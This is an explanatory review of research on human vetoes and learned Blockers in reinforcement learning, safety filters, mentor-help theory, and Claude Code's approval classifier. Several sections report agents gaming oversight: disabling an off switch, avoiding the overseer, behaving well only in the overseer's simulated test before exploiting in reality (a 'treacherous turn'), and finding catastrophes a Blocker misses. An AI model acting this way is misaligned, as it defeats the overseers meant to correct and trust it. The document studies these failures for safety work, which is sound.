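ℓ(s) is positive if the state looks safe and negative if it is a failure. The maximum is over the states s′ that the robot can reach with its next action. V(s) is the worst value of ℓ that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can. If V(s) is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure.

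In PuckWorld-L, for example, let ℓ be the puck's distance from the forbidden area, and suppose the puck can only brake, not turn. At full speed and a distance of 0.20, it can stop about 0.04 from the edge, so V is about 0.04. At a distance of 0.10, ℓ is still positive but V is negative, because the puck will cross the edge even if it starts braking immediately. A human who labels only the forbidden area provides ℓ, and the model computes V.

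In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up a green block without knocking over the red blocks on either side. In a recorded failure, the safety value became negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the problem only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 attempts, the robot knocked over a block 36% of the time without the safety filter and 20% with it. It completed the task safely in all the other attempts.

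The real robot had to lift an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so the robot learned to lift the bag from the closed end. It spilled sweets in 73.4% of attempts without the filter and in 26.4% (4 of 15) with it. In three of those four, it spilled a single sweet. The filter rarely interfered with a good policy.

HIRL was never tested on delayed catastrophes. This experiment is the closest recent equivalent to such a test, but its data came from a different kind of supervision. Of the 1,300 recordings used to train the model, 150 were demonstrations that spilled sweets. Nakamura and colleagues say that the model needs some unsafe data to predict unsafe outcomes. Spilling sweets does little harm, but a model of road accidents would need data from a simulator or from accidents that had already happened.

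Other robotics researchers have combined prediction with human interventions, as MBHI does. According to *ReAP* (2026), a system by Liu and colleagues (2024) learns to recognise failures from the states in which people intervened, and also predicts future states and detects unfamiliar ones. A later version, Sirius-Fleet, uses such predictions to guide human intervention across several robots. ReAP's method learns from whether each whole attempt succeeded or failed.

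### Giving the human a forecast

A program can help the human see danger coming, instead of predicting it after the human has left. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) showed an overseer the path a simulated car would take over the next 10 steps, or one second, if it kept repeating its current action. The overseer could take control if that path led to a crash.

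When the human intervened, the program assumed that the human's action would also be better than the agent's in the next few predicted states, and trained the agent to prefer it there. After 10,000 training steps, the agent reached its destination in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best of the other methods. The human controlled the car for 29% of those training steps, compared with 49% for that other method.

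It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the forecast. In a separate test with a program in place of the human, the agent succeeded in 81% of drives. Without the extra training on predicted states, this fell to 42%, even though the program still used forecasts to decide when to intervene. Applying each correction to four future states worked best. Over longer periods, the human's original action was less likely to be right. All the experiments were in simulation, and success in a test drive is a much weaker standard than no catastrophe during training.

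A person can also explore dangers inside a learned simulator. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) built one from recordings of earlier drives in a racing game. The user drives in this simulator for a few minutes and can leave the road or hit another car without causing harm in the game. The user then compares pairs of clips and says whether safety was the reason for each preference. The program learns a reward from these answers, and a planner uses this reward to drive.

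In experiments with real users, giving safety reasons could make the agent significantly safer, but sometimes worsened its performance or other aspects of safety. This approach does not require a person to watch every training step, but the planner can still cause an accident if the learned reward omits a danger or the simulator predicts the wrong result.

In *Parenting*, Frye and Feige gradually extend the agent's foresight. The human first compares single actions, then clips of two steps, then three, and so on. A good opening move in chess may look pointless until the human sees the moves that follow, and longer clips let the human judge the result without having to discover the strategy. They tested this in grid worlds with a program in place of the human. For a delayed catastrophe, a clip would have to be long enough to include the harm, so either the harm must already have happened or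 a model must be able to predict it.

### When the prediction is wrong

With look-ahead, the human has to foresee less but still has to recognise the harm when it appears. Someone also has to choose how far ahead MBHI looks, which Xu and colleagues accept takes some understanding of the task. They suggest that future versions should adjust the distance automatically. Their longest look-ahead was 10 steps, far less than the hundreds of frames between a mistake in Pong and the lost point. The method by Nakamura and colleagues doesn't need a fixed number of steps, because each state's value depends on the values of the states after it, but errors in the model can still spread from one value to the next.

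These errors can make a blocker too cautious or not cautious enough. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model of a car on data in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The filter then treated situations as hopeless if the car could escape only by turning right. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the opposite error. A model with no data on a robot entering a particular danger zone predicted that the robot would jump to safety. A blocker that relied on this prediction could let the robot drive straight into the zone.

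The Skittles robot had a similar problem with unfamiliar objects. Its filter still worked when the bag was a different colour, but failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues think the model identified these bags as similar to the Skittles bag but could not predict how they would move.

Even in a simple test with good data, the filter was less reliable than HIRL would require. Nakamura and colleagues compared its classifications with the exact answer for a simulated car avoiding one obstacle. The filter classified a little over 1% of the unsafe states as safe. It took control in 250 situations from which escape was possible and kept the car safe in 240 of them.

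Making a safety filter stricter can cause it to reject safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines filters that work from a compressed description of the camera images. If this description leaves out the detail that separates a safe action from a dangerous one, the filter can't distinguish them, so setting it to accept very few failures makes it reject both.

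Early warnings are also harder to get right than late ones. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tests whether failures can be predicted from the internal activity of neural networks that control robots. It measures accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The predictors scored about 0.8 over all the test data, but 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79) before the estimated point of no return, when a warning could still help.

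## What can be proved about learning with a supervisor

Most of the blockers in these experiments made mistakes once the dangers became complicated. Researchers have proved how much harm a supervisor's errors can do, and when an agent can safely rely on its supervisor less over time. The theorems are about simplified models of learning, but their assumptions are explicit, so one can check whether HIRL satisfies them.

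### Blocking actions with imperfect knowledge

Suppose a supervisor scores each action instead of allowing or blocking it. Let Q*(s, a) be the true value of action a in state s, which Q-learning tries to estimate. The supervisor's own estimate, Q_H(s, a), differs from Q*(s, a) by at most β for every action in every state.

The supervisor blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. Abel and colleagues prove that this rule never blocks the best action, and that every action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best. The proof has two steps:

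1. The estimate for the best action is at most β too low. The highest estimate belongs to an action that is truly no better than the best one, and it is at most β too high. The two estimates therefore differ by at most 2β, so the supervisor allows the best action.
2. If the supervisor allows some other action, its estimate is at most 2β below the estimate for the best action. Its true value may be β lower than its estimate, and the best action's true value may be β higher. The true values therefore differ by at most 2β + β + β = 4β.

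For example, if β = 5 and the highest estimate is 95, the supervisor blocks every action with an estimate below 85.

| Action | True value | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 100 | 95 | Allow |
| Turn left | 80 | 85 | Allow |
| Turn right | 89 | 84 | Block |
| Accelerate | −200 | −196 | Block |

Turning left is 20 points worse than braking, the largest gap the theorem permits. The supervisor allows turning left but blocks turning right, even though turning right is better than turning left. The rule can therefore block good actions, as long as they are not the best.

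Rough estimates are enough if catastrophes are much worse than everything else. In the lava grid, falling in loses 200 points and the best action is always worth between 0 and 1. A supervisor whose estimates were wrong by up to 49 points would still block every step into the lava. But the estimates have to be this accurate everywhere. If the supervisor overlooks one pit and values stepping into it at 0, the error bound β is at least 200 and the theorem no longer guarantees that the supervisor blocks any of the lava.

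The true values also include everything that happens later, so the theorem covers delayed catastrophes. For example, a supervisor with accurate estimates would stop a car from speeding long before it reached an obstacle. But such a supervisor would need to understand the task very well.

### Small losses add up

Abel and colleagues also claim that the total value of the agent's policy is never more than 4β below the optimum. Their proof does not show this, because it compares single actions on the assumption that the agent acts perfectly afterwards. The agent may choose another poor action at the next step.

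A world with one state is enough for a counterexample. The agent can work, which earns 1 point, or wait, which earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, always working is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. Waiting once and then always working is worth 99. The two actions differ by only 1 point, so a supervisor with β = 0.25 may allow both. An agent that always waits is then 100 points below the optimum, but the claim limits the loss to 1.

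To find the correct limit, let D be the most the agent can lose in total from any state. It loses at most 4β on the present action and at most D from the next state onwards, discounted by γ. So D ≤ 4β + γD, which gives

D ≤ 4β/(1 − γ)

With the discount factor of 0.99 from the Atari experiments, this is 100 times the loss that Abel and colleagues claim.

The correction matters for safety because a small average loss can reflect a small chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe costs 200 points, an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one loses 0.2 points on average. A supervisor with β = 0.05 might allow that action at every step. If the agent took it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%.

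### Measuring the chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model around this kind of accumulating risk. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ for the round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, if none has happened so far. The chance of surviving all T rounds is the product

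μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life people can observe whether an accident happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

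This goal is much stricter than the one in most learning theory, which only requires the *average* loss per round to approach zero. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, and each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The average added risk is only 0.01% per round, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

### Why an agent may have to keep asking

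An agent might face 1,000 situations that have nothing in common. In each one, it has two possible actions, one of them fatal, and only the mentor knows which. Each guess halves the agent's chance of survival, so if it asks about 990 situations and guesses in the other ten, its chance of surviving them all is 1 in 1,024.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can face almost certain catastrophe even if similar situations usually have similar answers and each mistake is only slightly risky. In their example, situations are points on a line divided into equal sections. In each section, one action is completely safe, and the other is riskiest in the middle and harmless at the edges. Knowing which action is safe in one section does not help the agent work out which is safe in any other.

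Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks only 100 questions. A wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent has to guess in at least 9,900 sections, so it takes the wrong action about 495,000 times. Its chance of survival is about four in a million, whereas the mentor would certainly survive.

The agent could solve this problem by asking once in every section, but it would then fail in a world with more sections. Plaut and colleagues show that any method that asks in a vanishing share of rounds has regret approaching 1 in some worlds. In those worlds, an agent must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

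This is a worst-case result, and many environments are easier. But the situations in the proof come from the same uniform distribution throughout, so a fixed distribution is not enough to make a general guarantee possible.

### When the agent can ask less often

Plaut and colleagues also describe an algorithm that achieves both goals under these assumptions:

- The mentor follows one fixed policy and is always available to answer before the agent acts. The agent becomes almost as safe as this mentor, so a careless mentor produces a careless agent.
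- The mentor's policy belongs to a class of policies that the agent knows and can learn.
- The mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation.
- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.

The proofs work with either of two definitions of a learnable class. One requires a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of Pong rules that block "down" below a certain height has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can block "down" at the higher of two positions while allowing it at the lower one. With this definition, the situations must also be reasonably spread out, meaning that no region can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution,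 for some fixed number σ. The distribution can otherwise change from round to round, even in response to the agent.

The other definition requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes even if an opponent chooses every situation. If the paddle has 100 possible heights, there are 101 possible rules. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining rules eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most six mistakes.

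Local generalisation puts a limit on the cost of a mistake. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number. Without this assumption, Plaut and colleagues show that the task can be impossible even when the mentor's policy is simple. Suppose the mentor acts differently in just one of 10,000 sections, and any departure from the mentor's policy is fatal. An agent that has asked in 100 sections has a 99% chance of not having found the exception.

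The algorithm works as follows:

1. **Propose an action.** The agent keeps a list of candidate policies, with a weight for each. It picks one at random according to these weights and considers the action that policy recommends.
2. **Check whether the situation is familiar.** It finds the most similar earlier situation where the mentor chose the same action. If this is too far away, it asks the mentor.
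3. **Ask occasional extra questions.** The agent also asks at random, even in familiar situations, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes small, and the familiarity check limits the risk of each one. Plaut and colleagues show that the total added risk, roughly the number of mistakes multiplied by the largest risk from any one mistake, approaches zero as runs get longer.

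### Actions with lasting effects

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations. If the agent drives so fast that a crash is unavoidable, the mentor would also crash from there, so the agent's regret is zero even though the mentor would never have driven that fast. Delayed catastrophes therefore require a different comparison.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as the difference in total reward between a mentor and an agent that start from the same state and run separately. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever. Without help, an agent cannot tell which action is which, and it cannot try again after choosing.

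An agent with a low enough total risk in the earlier model also provably earns almost as much reward per step as the mentor. If the total added risk is at most R and rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent earns at most (T + 1)R less reward than the mentor over T steps. Roughly, the agent is unlikely to end up on a worse course than the mentor, and if it does, it loses at most 1 point per step. Because R approaches zero, the average loss per step does too, though the total loss can still grow.

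The proof keeps the earlier assumptions and applies local generalisation to the effects of actions, so the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. It also assumes that the agent can see the complete state.

In these results, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table ignores the formula's constants, so it shows how the share of questions changes, not how many questions a real system would ask.

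| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of questions in 1 million steps | Share in 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 1% |
| 3 | 18% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 43% |
| 25,200 | 99.97% | 99.96% |

The last row uses the size of the Blocker's input picture. At that size, the guarantee would allow the agent to ask at almost every step. A short description that kept everything relevant to safety would greatly lower that limit, but someone would have to find one.

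Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way of recognising unfamiliar situations, which is still a major open problem, and part of the algorithm requires a lot of computation.

Their agent also ignores its rewards and learns only from the mentor, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will do better than the mentor. A HIRL agent learns from rewards and can become a much better player than its overseer. According to Plaut and colleagues, an earlier result by Vanessa Kosoy (2019) comes closer to covering this case. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but the result assumes a finite number of states and possible environments.

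*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that considers a very wide range of possible environments and returns control to a mentor when acting seems risky. The paper proves that the agent's average performance approaches that of its best mentor, and that its own reward-seeking does not cause any given event with a simple enough description before a mentor has caused it. The paper leaves a version that a computer could run to future work.

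### What a permanent handover would require

In HIRL, the human judges every action for a fixed time and then leaves. In the positive results by Plaut and colleagues, the agents ask the mentor questions less often over time but never stop entirely, so the mentor can never leave for good. Even in the easiest row of the table, the total rises from about 32,000 questions in a million steps to a million questions in 100 million steps.

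A Blocker trained on a fixed set of labels will usually make some errors. More labels would reduce the error rate, but any constant rate above zero makes a catastrophe almost certain in a long enough run.

Abel and colleagues say that their version of the handover prevents all catastrophes if the classifier can learn which actions are catastrophic. This is true only if "learn" means getting every case right. In the usual sense, a class is learnable if enough examples can make the classifier's error rate as small as desired, but not necessarily zero. This guarantee also applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the examples.

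A permanent handover is safe in a run of any length only if three conditions hold. The human's labels must follow a consistent rule that the Blocker can apply to its input. The labels must be enough to determine the right decision in every dangerous situation the agent can reach later. The overseer must always have a safe action to substitute.

Pong nearly met these conditions because the right decision depended almost entirely on the paddle's height. In Space Invaders, the extra starting positions probably helped because they exposed the Blocker to more dangers than the agent would normally reach.

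Pong and Space Invaders also had a replacement action that was always safe. This makes them easier than the worlds in the negative proof, where either action might be dangerous. In these two games, a Blocker that stopped everything unfamiliar could avoid every catastrophe, although the agent might never learn to play.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies this trade-off in a model with no mentor. The agent can always decline to act, which is safe but earns nothing. If every situation is far from what the agent knows, it cannot safely find out where acting would be worthwhile, and its average loss compared with the best policy cannot be guaranteed to approach zero.

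Road Runner violated several of the conditions. Some labels were wrong, the agent encountered different situations as it learned, and the Blocker had no action that was safe everywhere. A single frame also did not show how the Coyote was moving, so two identical frames could need different decisions, and no classifier can be right about both.

The guarantee by Plaut and colleagues allows for changing situations, like those in Road Runner, as long as the mentor keeps answering. But the human left after the handover, so an agent that recognised the top right corner as unfamiliar would have had no one to ask for help.

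Saunders and colleagues' proposal to call the human back for unfamiliar situations would bring HIRL closer to these theorems, but deciding what counts as familiar could be difficult. In Evans's measurements of Pong, "down" was catastrophic just over 20 units from the zone but harmless from about 23. The risk falls from 1 to 0 over about three units, so L must be at least 1/3. To keep the risk of a mistake below 1 in 1,000, the guarantee would require that the human had already been asked about a position within 0.003 units, which in practice means the same height. A person could label every height in Pong, but not every possible screen in Road Runner.

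## What an agent learns from being blocked

An agent that asks a mentor for help sees the right action and can copy it, but a HIRL agent gets less direct information from a veto. If it proposes "down" in Pong when the paddle is just above the forbidden zone, the Blocker sends "up" to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty and an image of a higher paddle. What it learns depends on whether its program records "down" or "up" as the action taken.

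When the Blocker replaces "down" with "up" and the program records the proposed action, the agent learns that "down" moves the paddle up and loses points. This is true only in Pong with a Blocker. If the program records the executed action instead, the agent learns what "up" does and nothing about "down". The program then has to leave out the penalty, because it would count against "up", the safe action. Either way, the agent doesn't find out what "down" would have done if it hadn't been blocked.

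Saunders and colleagues do not say which action their programs recorded. It was presumably the one the agent proposed, because they penalise the agent for choosing the unsafe action and say that frequent blocking "essentially changes each game's transition function".

### A model of overridden actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents that learn from the executed action. They add a sixth item to the five that define a Markov decision process:

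P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without an overseer, it equals the probability that the policy gives to a. Suppose that just above the zone, a policy chooses "down" 30% of the time and "up" 70%. With a perfect Blocker, the game receives "up" every time. Langlois and Everitt call the extended model a modified-action Markov decision process. The override can depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act.

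The learning methods under comparison are all meant to find the same best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process, but they can lead to different policies once somebody overrides the agent. Two of them are versions of Sarsa, which is related to Q-learning but values the next state by the action that follows there instead of the best action available.

| Method | What it assumes about the next step | Response to overrides |
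|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The agent will take the best action | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | The agent's own policy will choose the action | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action is the one the environment really received | Accounts for later overrides but not for one in the current step |
| Evolution strategy | Nothing, because it compares the total rewards of whole policies | Adapts fully |

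Q-learning doesn't account for overrides because its update uses the estimated value of the best action in the next state, even if an overseer would block that action. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning's estimates approach the true values for the environment without overrides. Their result extends an earlier one by Orseau and Armstrong (2016) about temporary interruptions.

The proof requires the environment to execute every action in every state repeatedly, but a perfect Blocker stops every catastrophic action. The agent therefore never gets direct evidence about those actions. If its value estimate for one of them happens to be high, the agent may keep proposing that action forever.

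Empirical Sarsa can learn to seek states where the overseer interferes less, for instance by hiding or disabling an off switch. An evolution strategy can learn this too, and also learn a policy that gets past the overseer's checks.

### An overseer that tests the agent first

Langlois and Everitt tested all four methods on a small task with a flaw in its reward. The agent first chooses to do the task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task properly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting the flaw earns one more point in either setting. The agent can also abort, which loses 3 points.

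The overseer supervises only the real task. Before the agent acts in that task, the overseer runs the agent's policy in the simulation and forces the agent to abort if the policy exploits the flaw. Langlois and Everitt trained each method 100 times for ten million steps, and every run of a given method ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Method | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
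|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8.

When the overseer forces a Q-learning agent to abort, the program records the loss of 3 points against "abort", not "exploit". The agent also explores at random, so it doesn't always exploit in the simulation, and the overseer occasionally lets a real exploit through. That earns 3 points, which keeps the agent's estimated value of exploiting high.

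Empirical Sarsa learns that reality usually ends badly, so it stays in the simulation, but it doesn't learn that this happens because it exploits the flaw. The evolution strategy finds the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the test and exploit the flaw in reality. It needed far more training than the other methods to find this policy. Langlois and Everitt compare the policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until its overseer trusts it with something more important. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because their failed attempts to exploit the flaw make it obvious to the overseer.

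### Where the Atari agents fit

Double DQN is a form of Q-learning, so it would ignore the Blocker if its program recorded executed actions. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the program records proposed actions instead, the override becomes part of the environment and Q-learning accounts for it. This is possible only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, as the Blocker's does. The Double DQN agent in the Atari study therefore probably adapts to the Blocker. In Space Invaders, it learned to stay where it received no penalties, which is consistent with adapting.

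It is less clear whether A3C ignores the override or adapts to it. A3C changes the probabilities of actions directly, as does an older method, REINFORCE. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE in a game with three choices worth 1, 0 and −1 points, where the override made the agent's favourite choices the least likely to take effect. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst choice and averaged 0.55 points, while Q-learning favoured the best one and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the best and the middle one and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the override nor adapted to it. Langlois and Everitt left a precise description of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

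This matters less if the A3C program recorded the actions the agent proposed, because the agent then faced an ordinary environment in which some actions brought a penalty. The agent did learn to avoid most vetoes in Pong.

The claims about hiding from an overseer or getting past its checks rest partly on causal diagrams of the agent and its environment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) warns that such diagrams are reliable only if the parts of the system that make no decisions do not adapt to changes elsewhere. A fixed Blocker meets this condition, but one that researchers keep retraining on the agent's latest behaviour may not. The condition does not affect the Q-learning result, because that result follows from the update rule.

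### A lander that never lands

An agent can learn to avoid vetoes and still be useless. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander with RLIF, which penalises interventions. An overseer stopped the lander when it descended too fast near the ground. The lander learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground.

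The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Suppose one policy hovers and another lands, and the overseer stops neither. A policy that chooses between them at random at the start of each run also avoids interventions, and its shares are an average of theirs. The possible sets of shares form a shape with flat sides. Those with the fewest interventions make up one face, which may be a single corner or a whole side.

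If the overseer blocks every action that differs from the best one, only one policy avoids intervention, so avoiding intervention amounts to doing the task perfectly. But many policies, including useless ones, avoid intervention when the overseer blocks just one bad action in one state.

No rule for choosing among these policies can be right for every task. Whichever policy the rule picks, another policy on the same face spends a different share of its time on some action, and can be better if the task rewards or penalises that action. For example, a rule that picks landing would be wrong for a task that rewards hovering.

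Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by the largest difference in task reward between any two policies that avoid them. When this difference is small, every such policy earns nearly as much task reward as the best one.

### Weak and informative interventions

Pronovost and colleagues also propose RIFT, a method that starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations and penalizes the agent for departing from that policy. Among policies that avoid interventions, RIFT therefore favors those closest to the demonstrations.

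The experiment comparing the methods replaced the human with a program that knew the best policy. The program stopped the agent when an action was worse than the best one by more than a set tolerance. A larger tolerance makes the interventions less informative. RLIF did well when the tolerance was small but got worse as it grew. RIFT improved on its starting policy across the range of tolerances, and its advantage was greatest when the tolerance was large and the starting policy was good.

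They then made the overseer slow or unreliable. The table shows how often the trained lander succeeded without an overseer.

| Overseer during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the lander on time | 62% | 99% |
| Stops it 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops it 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps where it should act | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops about 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

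The RLIF results varied widely between runs. Most rows have 95% confidence intervals of about ±20 percentage points, so small differences between results mean little.

RIFT's advantage comes from the information in its starting policy. Pronovost and colleagues also started RIFT from a policy trained only to avoid interventions. That policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely improved it. In another test, the overseer reacted only to the lander's horizontal movement, and RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground.

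Missed interventions did little harm in RIFT because they were random. An overseer that misses half of the actions it should penalize only halves the average penalty. In HIRL, every miss allows a catastrophe, and the early Blocker's misses in Road Runner were not random.

RLIF and RIFT assume that the task reward is unknown, whereas HIRL still uses it. A lander trained with HIRL would earn points for landing and none for hovering. But the task reward can also favour a dangerous policy. Some policies avoid vetoes because the Blocker fails to recognise the catastrophes they cause, and in Road Runner the agent found one of these that scored well.

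### Choosing the penalty and the replacement action

A penalty can be much smaller when the overseer also blocks the action. Suppose the program records proposed actions, and the agent could have chosen the replacement a* for itself. Let V(s′) be the total reward it expects from the next state onwards. Its two options are worth

- proposing the unsafe action a: r* + γV(s′)
- proposing the safe action a*: R(s, a*) + γV(s′)

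Whether the agent proposes a blocked action or a* itself, the environment receives a*, so the future is the same. The agent therefore gets more reward by proposing a* whenever the penalty r* is lower than the ordinary reward R(s, a*). Without a veto, the penalty would have to outweigh everything the agent could gain from the catastrophe. This difference may be why HIRL worked in Space Invaders, where reward clipping limited the penalty to −1. No clipped reward is lower than −1, so proposing a blocked shot never gave more reward than making the same move without firing.

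If the overseer gives no penalty, an agent earns the same reward for trying a blocked action as for choosing the safe action that replaces it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. The agent may therefore learn an unsafe policy that works only while the safeguard is in place. In the PuckWorld test without penalties, agents learned to avoid the obstacle only because the Blockers sometimes failed.

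A larger penalty leaves more room for errors in the agent's estimates, but it can drive the agent away from places where it could act safely. Suppose an agent that samples its actions, as A3C does, proposes a blocked action in 1% of its steps in one part of a game. A penalty of 50 points reduces its reward there by an average of 0.5 points per step. If it earns 0.3 points per step there before penalties, it does better to leave. False positives make this worse, because the agent is also penalized for safe actions.

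The replacement action can itself give the agent a reason to provoke a block. Suppose a skilled driver who takes over can bring the car to a position worth 60 points, while the agent's best safe action leads to one worth 50 (both numbers are invented). The agent gains by provoking a takeover if the penalty for it is less than 10 points.

If the replacement is worse than the best safe action, the agent has a reason to choose that safe action itself, even without a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues describe methods that replace an unsafe action with a random safe one. If the safe actions are worth 10, 6 and 2 points, the agent earns 6 on average by proposing an unsafe action, which is less than the 10 it would get from the best safe action.

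Ending the run at a veto can also act as a severe penalty. Pronovost and colleagues tried this with a lander agent that received no other penalty for interventions. The agent could earn nothing after a stop, so it learned to avoid stops, and its success rate fell sharply. They recommend that the program still count the value of the state in which the run stopped. HIRL normally avoids this problem because the game continues after a veto.

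### Should the agent learn to avoid vetoes?

An agent that ignores vetoes keeps showing the overseer what it would do without them. It would also keep providing examples for training the Blocker, and it has no incentive to interfere with the overseer. In a grid world where an off switch could stop the agent on its way to a goal, Langlois and Everitt found that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable the switch, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did.

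However, each attempt is another chance for the Blocker to fail. If the Pong agent had kept attempting a catastrophe once every 166 frames, it would have made about 60,000 attempts in ten million frames. A Blocker that missed one attempt in 10,000 at random would have let about six through. The trained agent's rate was one attempt every 100,000 frames, or 100 attempts in ten million, and the same Blocker would have a 99% chance of stopping them all.

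Ignoring overrides can also make an agent careless about damage to itself. In a second grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they valued later steps as if they would still be in control. Agents trained with the two methods that had led agents to disable the off switch avoided the whisky.

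Langlois and Everitt suggest that understanding how agents respond to overrides could help prevent failures like the one in Road Runner. But an agent that ignored vetoes might still have learned to die in the corner. It would have received the extra points whenever the Blocker missed a death. Because the Blocker stopped most deaths elsewhere, the deaths in the corner would have been among the few the agent could learn from.

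For HIRL, an agent that learns to avoid vetoes therefore seems better, provided it cannot disable the Blocker. But if vetoes become rarer, the agent may have become safer or may have found catastrophic actions the Blocker misses, so someone still has to check the actions the Blocker allows.

The designer can make this choice separately for each override. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent could behave well in both grid worlds if its designer decided which overrides to treat as part of the environment. When the Blocker intervenes, a program could record the proposed action, so that the agent learns to avoid vetoes. When a person uses an off switch, the program could record the executed action, so that the agent does not learn to resist the switch.

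## Vetoes and automatic blockers in systems used in 2026

Software developers now veto the actions of AI agents as part of their ordinary work. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, a language model edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer. In manual mode, the developer approves or rejects most of these actions individually before they run. In auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on most of its plans in August 2026, a classifier reviews actions in the developer's place.

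Like Claude Code, HIRL hands oversight from a person to a program, but it does so while the agent is training, whereas Claude Code is a finished product. Anthropic's accounts of its classifier describe a language model that follows written rules, and do not mention training it to copy users' vetoes. These accounts are therefore evidence about how reliably people and classifiers stop dangerous actions, but not about whether a classifier can learn to do so from people.

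### How often people stop a dangerous command

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone does not show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

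Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to measure attention directly. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to show that manual review works badly. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and they worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk. In the Atari experiments, the overseers only had to watch for one outcome, which they had chosen themselves, and they probably blocked far more than 13.6% of catastrophes. An overseer in Pong who blocked only 13.6% would have let about 760 catastrophes happen while collecting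 the 120 vetoes that the Blocker learned from.

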